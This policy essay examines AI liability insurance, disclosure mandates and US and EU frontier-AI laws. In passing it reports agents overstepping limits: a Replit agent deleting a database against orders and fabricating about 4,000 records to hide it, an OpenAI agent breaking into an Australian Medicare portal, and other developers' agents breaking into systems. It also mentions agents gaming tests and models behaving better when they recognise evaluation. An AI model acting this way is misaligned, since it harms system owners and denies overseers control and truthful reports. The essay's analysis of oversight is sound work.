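AIUC ties its insurance to a certificate. Its *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) announced a policy for voice agents from the audio company ElevenLabs, covering mistakes such as giving a customer wrong information. To get the certificate, ElevenLabs' system went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and mishaps based on documented failures.

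These limits are small. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, is suing Google for at least $110 million, more than twice the highest limit in the table, over false statements in an AI-generated search summary. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

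A firm's ordinary insurance may also not cover an agent's mistake. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the databases of PocketOS, a software company. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that cyber insurance usually assumes an intruder, whereas this agent had valid credentials. Chaucer and Armilla (2026) now sell a joint product for this problem. Chaucer's part covers security breaches, and Armilla's covers losses from a model's behaviour when no breach has occurred.

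### Do insurers act as regulators?

In 2012 the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can do much of a regulator's work. They have to estimate harm, decide which precautions are worthwhile and investigate accidents. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can also charge careless customers more, make them pay part of each loss, or refuse to insure them. Some insurers fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules.

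Steam boilers are the classic example. In the nineteenth century the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. An engineer could find corrosion before a boiler burst, and an explosion left no doubt that something had failed. Better steel, engineering codes and state laws also made boilers safer, so it is hard to say how much the insurers contributed.

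Anaesthesia offers better evidence. Malpractice insurers and American anaesthetists pooled records of past claims to work out safer practices, and doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that many experts credit the project with a major part of the improvement. Death and brain damage are hard to overlook, so the claims were a good record of what had gone wrong.

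In 2022, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued against relying on insurers as regulators. In Trout's summary, they give examples of insurers failing to control moral hazard, underpricing policies to win customers, and encouraging policyholders to tick boxes or hide information.

The history of cyber insurance supports much of their criticism. Trout and colleagues say insurers kept their loss records private and struggled to agree on minimum security measures. When cover is cheap and insurers compete for customers, an insurer that demands better security can lose business to one that doesn't. Insurers could have pushed firms much earlier to adopt multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Premiums jumped in 2020 and 2021 after a surge in ransomware, attacks in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. Insurers have since agreed on some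 minimum measures, including multi-factor authentication.

So insurers did eventually improve security, after a kind of attack that is obvious to its victims had led to many expensive claims. A hidden fault creates much less pressure. As with liability, if only a tenth of the harm leads to claims, the insurer saves only that tenth when the firm repairs the fault, so the discount it offers will be too small to pay for many worthwhile repairs.

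Insurance can still correct other weaknesses in a firm's incentives. Trout argues that it can help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, because customers already give companies some reason to make safe products. Annual premiums for such accidents would make a developer pay in advance for harm that might otherwise bankrupt it. Trout doesn't expect this market to develop by itself. He suggests legally requiring developers to buy catastrophe cover, ideally from an insurer they own jointly, and banning them from meeting the requirement through an insurer that covers only its own parent company.

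The threat of losing insurance can also make companies less willing to hear about their own safety problems. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of the White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could sometimes deny executives liability cover over a safety problem that staff had reported internally under September's voluntary White House accord. He thought this would strengthen the accord, but it would also give executives a reason to discourage such reports.

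### Insuring a catastrophe

Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring disasters too large for private companies. Electric utilities would not invest in reactors until insurance limited what an accident could cost them, and in the 1950s Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to set out who would pay. Each operator must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all US reactor operators contribute, up to a fixed amount each. The act limits the industry's liability to the total of these two layers and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any remaining harm. The shared layer gives operators a financial interest in the safety of each other's plants.

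Insurers also estimated the danger of nuclear reactors better than the government did. Before there was much operating experience, they expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years. Trout and colleagues cite a later study that found the insurers' estimate roughly right. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators set up an institute that inspects plants and pools incident records. An insurer the operators jointly own gives discounts for good results. Serious incidents have declined sharply since, although federal regulators also tightened their rules after the accident.

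Trout and colleagues propose a similar jointly owned insurer for the leading AI developers. Reactor operators mostly served separate regions, so they could share information without losing customers to each other, whereas AI developers compete directly and guard their methods. Nuclear inspectors also knew fairly well which faults to look for.

They expect private insurers to cope with AI disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and think governments would have to provide most of the cover above about $50 billion. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and major construction projects halted until governments stepped in. A similar withdrawal after an AI disaster could cost far more than the disaster itself. Some industry officials have already asked the US government to cover part of developers' liability.

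The main objection to government cover is that a company takes less care if it expects the government to pay, which Trout calls *charity hazard*. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. If it were fully liable, it would expect to pay $200 million a year. If the government covered everything above $50 billion for free, that would fall to $50 million. A developer worth less than $50 billion would expect to pay the same either way, because it can't pay more than it is worth. Free public cover would therefore reduce care most at the largest companies.

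The government could charge developers for the cover, but to set a fee that rewarded safety, officials would have to measure the hidden faults that insurers can't. Refusing to offer cover wouldn't entirely solve the problem either, since developers may expect the government to rescue them anyway. Trout and colleagues also argue that a public guarantee would encourage private insurers to take on more of the risk, which would give them a reason to inspect developers.

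### Does any policy price misalignment?

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements rather than their contracts. They found that insurers specialise by type of loss. Munich Re emphasises declining model performance, Armilla hallucinations, and Coalition deepfake fraud. These are mostly errors and security problems.

Cowbell's policy for small and medium-sized American businesses, due on 1 January 2027, is closer to covering misalignment. It will cover losses when an AI system exceeds its authority or acts without required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Trout and colleagues list "alignment failures" among the common faults of AI agents. Their example is a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a database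 after being told to change nothing, then invented about 4,000 records to cover it up. But their category also includes agents misunderstanding instructions, which is a capability failure.

An insurer can pay for a deleted database without knowing whether the agent was incompetent or misaligned, so existing policies can cover some of the damage that misalignment causes. Misalignment is harder to price because insurers rely on tests and past performance. An agent that cheats undetected has an excellent record, and could qualify for a lower premium than an honest agent that sometimes fails. AIUC's simulations could catch some cheating, but they are based on documented failures.

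Munich Re says that insuring a model's performance can shorten the sales process by removing the need for long customer trials. That is reasonable for its example of a fraud detector, because the customer eventually discovers the frauds it missed and can claim for them. But if a coding agent writes code just to pass the tests, fewer trials would give customers fewer chances to notice.

Insurers don't normally pay for harm that a customer causes on purpose, but Trout and colleagues say that traditional policies don't settle what happens when an agent deceives people against its developer's wishes. Other misalignment produces no claims, because users of a flattering chatbot or a clinging companion app may never think they have lost anything. Some insurers also avoid areas where the harm is obvious, as Armilla does by refusing to cover applications focused on mental health.

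A hidden fault in a widely used model is the hardest case for insurers. Trout and colleagues advise them to exclude losses caused by the underlying model's provider until they can manage the risk. To enforce that exclusion, an insurer has to trace a loss to the model, which requires detailed records of what the AI agent did. Insurers may therefore demand records that could help reveal a hidden fault, even though they would not pay for the damage it caused.

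## Does mandatory disclosure bring hidden failures to light?

Customers, courts and insurers can penalize a developer only for faults they find out about. Trials sometimes expose internal documents, but only after someone has been harmed and has sued. A government can act earlier by requiring developers to report what they know. This requirement may be unnecessary, because sellers of good products have a reason to publish evidence of their quality themselves.

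### Why silence can be bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained this reason in 1981. Suppose product quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each seller knows its own product's quality and can prove it for free. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's product was average, they would value it at 50, so every seller above 50 would publish. The remaining silent products would average 25, so sellers above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only the worst seller stayed silent, and buyers would treat silence as a sign of the lowest quality.

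The result changes if some sellers don't know their own quality, a case that the accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose half the sellers have tested their products and buyers can't tell which half. A silent seller may be hiding a bad result or may have no result. If buyers value a silent product at x, sellers who have tested publish only results above x. For buyers to be right on average, x has to equal the average quality of all the silent products:

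x = (½ × 50 + ½ × (x/100) × (x/2)) / (½ + ½ × (x/100))

Sellers hide results below about 41, so a seller with a result of 10 discloses nothing and buyers value its product at about 41. Even if 90% of sellers had tested, those with results below 24 would still hide them.

Buyers of AI systems rarely know which faults a developer has looked for. OpenAI, for example, had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so it had no result to disclose. Buyers also have to understand what a developer publishes. A customer who can't interpret a rate of covert actions won't pay more for a model with a low rate or avoid a developer that doesn't report one. An honest report can also be wrong if the model behaved better because it recognised the test.

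A legal duty to publish stops sellers from hiding results, but it doesn't make them run tests. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that it can even discourage testing, because a seller that has to publish every result can't hide the bad ones.

### Restaurant grades and surgeons' report cards

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. This was a favourable case for disclosure, since inspectors could see a dirty kitchen and diners could understand a letter grade. Jin and Leslie (2003) found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose, customers responded more to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

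*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) disputed the health result. Using better data, Ho and colleagues found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began. Illness then fell in Los Angeles as the outbreak passed, but it fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The reanalysis leaves open whether kitchens became cleaner, since higher scores could also mean that inspectors became more generous once a low grade could hurt a business.

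Publishing results can also change which work people accept. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients there with those in other states. Patients were better matched to hospitals, but surgeons operated on healthier people, who were less likely to raise their death rates. Overall, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest patients. The states had adjusted the rates for patients' health, but a surgeon can see risks that the adjustment leaves out. The study covers only the first few years, so it can't show whether publishing the rates did more good later.

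AI developers have even more control over their figures than surgeons did, because they usually choose the tests as well as the work.

### What the AI rules require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on *frontier models*, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under California's statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or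 cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

A system card counts as the report, so the law mostly requires every large developer to do what the leading ones already did. The report has to summarise tests for catastrophic risk, but it can leave out tests for flattery or cheating on ordinary coding tasks.

| Rule | What developers must disclose | To whom | Deadline for incidents | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
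|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Framework, model reports, critical safety incidents | The public; incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | No outside audit required | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | Nothing new | Not applicable | None | A state-registered auditor, if the developer hires one | None for developers that skip an audit |
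| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | The public; incidents to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after reasonable belief | No outside audit required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028) | Much the same, plus an audit report | The public; incidents to the state emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Independent auditor, every year | $1 million, then $3 million |
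| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models (fines possible since August 2026) | Risk assessments, test results, serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | AI Office, with outside evaluators under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
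| White House accord (September 2026) | No legal duty | Not applicable | No legal deadline | An outside auditor | None |

The New York details come from *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that amended the RAISE Act, and the Illinois details come mostly from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the Illinois penalties. In all three states, developers also have to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's Department of Financial Services can order further reporting or publication, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

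The states' fines are small. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU could fine a developer with revenue of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion.

Lawmakers removed independent audit requirements from two of the state laws before passing them. An earlier draft of the California bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required an audit every year from 2030, and New York dropped a similar requirement. Amendments to SB 53 also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

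Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. But the developer can forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes. The audit also mainly checks whether the company kept to its framework and the law, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

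California's two newer laws regulate auditors but don't require audits. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said that industry could not be expected "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Developers can still assess their own models, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says that if someone sues over harm from a model, the court may take an audit into account. That gives developers some reason to pay for one.

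The White House accord is not enforceable in court. It commits six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

### Would any of these rules have exposed the Medicare breach sooner?

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents released to Australia's parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got the portal's server to carry out its instructions, read internal program files and settings, and created a small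 test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't notice the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September, at least 29 days after that, OpenAI emailed the agency's inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

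SB 53 was already in force but probably didn't apply. It defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

- Someone gains access to or tampers with a model's weights, causing death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

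Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and nothing published about the breach suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. If the breach had been reportable, California's deadline would have been about 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. The New York and Illinois laws, which were not yet in force, have a 72-hour deadline that would have ended around 15 August. But they use the same four definitions as California's law, so they wouldn't have required a report either.

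The EU's code, which OpenAI has signed, comes closer because it requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. But it is unclear whether this breach was serious enough, or whether the code would apply to an internal model that broke into an Australian server.

Each of these reports would also have gone to officials rather than the victim. The American laws send them to state officials, who may pass them on but don't have to, and the EU's would have gone to Brussels. None of the three states requires a developer to tell the victim. A useful rule would require developers to notify the owner of any system their agents enter without permission. California may move partway toward this. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to consult experts and advise him by 16 November on whether incident reports should cover loss-of-control events.

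Even that would not have shortened the longest delay, because every deadline starts only when the developer knows about the incident or has good reason to suspect it. The 54 days before then would be shorter only if developers had to monitor their agents more closely. The state laws require this indirectly at most. A developer has to describe in its framework how it identifies incidents and manages risks from internal use, and then follow that framework. A company that promised weekly reviews of its agents' activity would break the law by skipping them, but it could promise less.

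Australia itself could have saved most of the last nine days by giving AI developers a staffed contact point. It plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### What companies publish without being told to

Voluntary disclosure has revealed a lot about hidden failures. OpenAI provided the evidence that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and Anthropic published its own worsening risk rating. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but found that not all of them reported consistently enough.

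The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, shows that AI companies vary widely in how much they disclose. It scores them on 100 questions, such as whether they disclose where their training data came from. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers asked companies to submit information and many revealed things they had not published before. The average fell to 40 in December 2025, but the researchers had changed the questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't prove that the same companies became more secretive. In the December 2025 index, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14.

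Still, scores ranging from 14 to 95 are hard to reconcile with Grossman and Milgrom's prediction. If buyers treated silence as proof of the worst quality, the lowest-scoring companies would have a strong reason to disclose more. Either most buyers don't know what a company has left out, or they don't care enough to change suppliers. The index also measures openness, not safety, so a company could score well by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model.

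### Does publication make companies look less hard?

Publishing incident counts can make a company look worse for searching more carefully. Suppose two companies' agents each break into 100 systems in a year. One company reviews most of its records and finds 80 of the break-ins, while the other reviews fewer and finds 20. If both publish what they found, the more careful company looks four times as dangerous.

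The events of 2026 don't show that this has happened. Anthropic published its models' break-ins soon after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack. But Hugging Face had discovered that attack itself, and everyone learned from the discovery that developers might be holding evidence of others. That made silence more suspicious, as Grossman and Milgrom would predict. Developers may search less eagerly when no victim has come forward, and even in 2026 Google reported Gemini's break-ins only after a newspaper asked.

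The state laws keep incident reports confidential, which makes honest reporting less damaging to a company with many incidents. The public will see only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Customers can't use these totals to choose between developers, so the reports add no commercial pressure. The pressure has to come from officials instead, and the penalties in these laws are mostly for missing documents, false statements and broken promises, not for having an unsafe model.

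As a compromise, American aviation has since the 1970s let pilots report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. But pilots generally know when they have made a mistake, whereas AI developers have to search for their agents' misbehaviour.

A regulator could therefore publish how well each company searches and keep the number of incidents confidential. An auditor could plant simulated break-ins in a developer's records and count how many its staff find. If they found 60 of 100 planted cases and 30 real ones, there would be about 50 real cases in total, assuming these were as easy to find as the planted ones. Real misbehaviour may be better hidden, so the estimate would probably be too low. The Illinois audit doesn't require such a test, but a developer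 could include one in its framework, and the auditor would then have to check that it was done.
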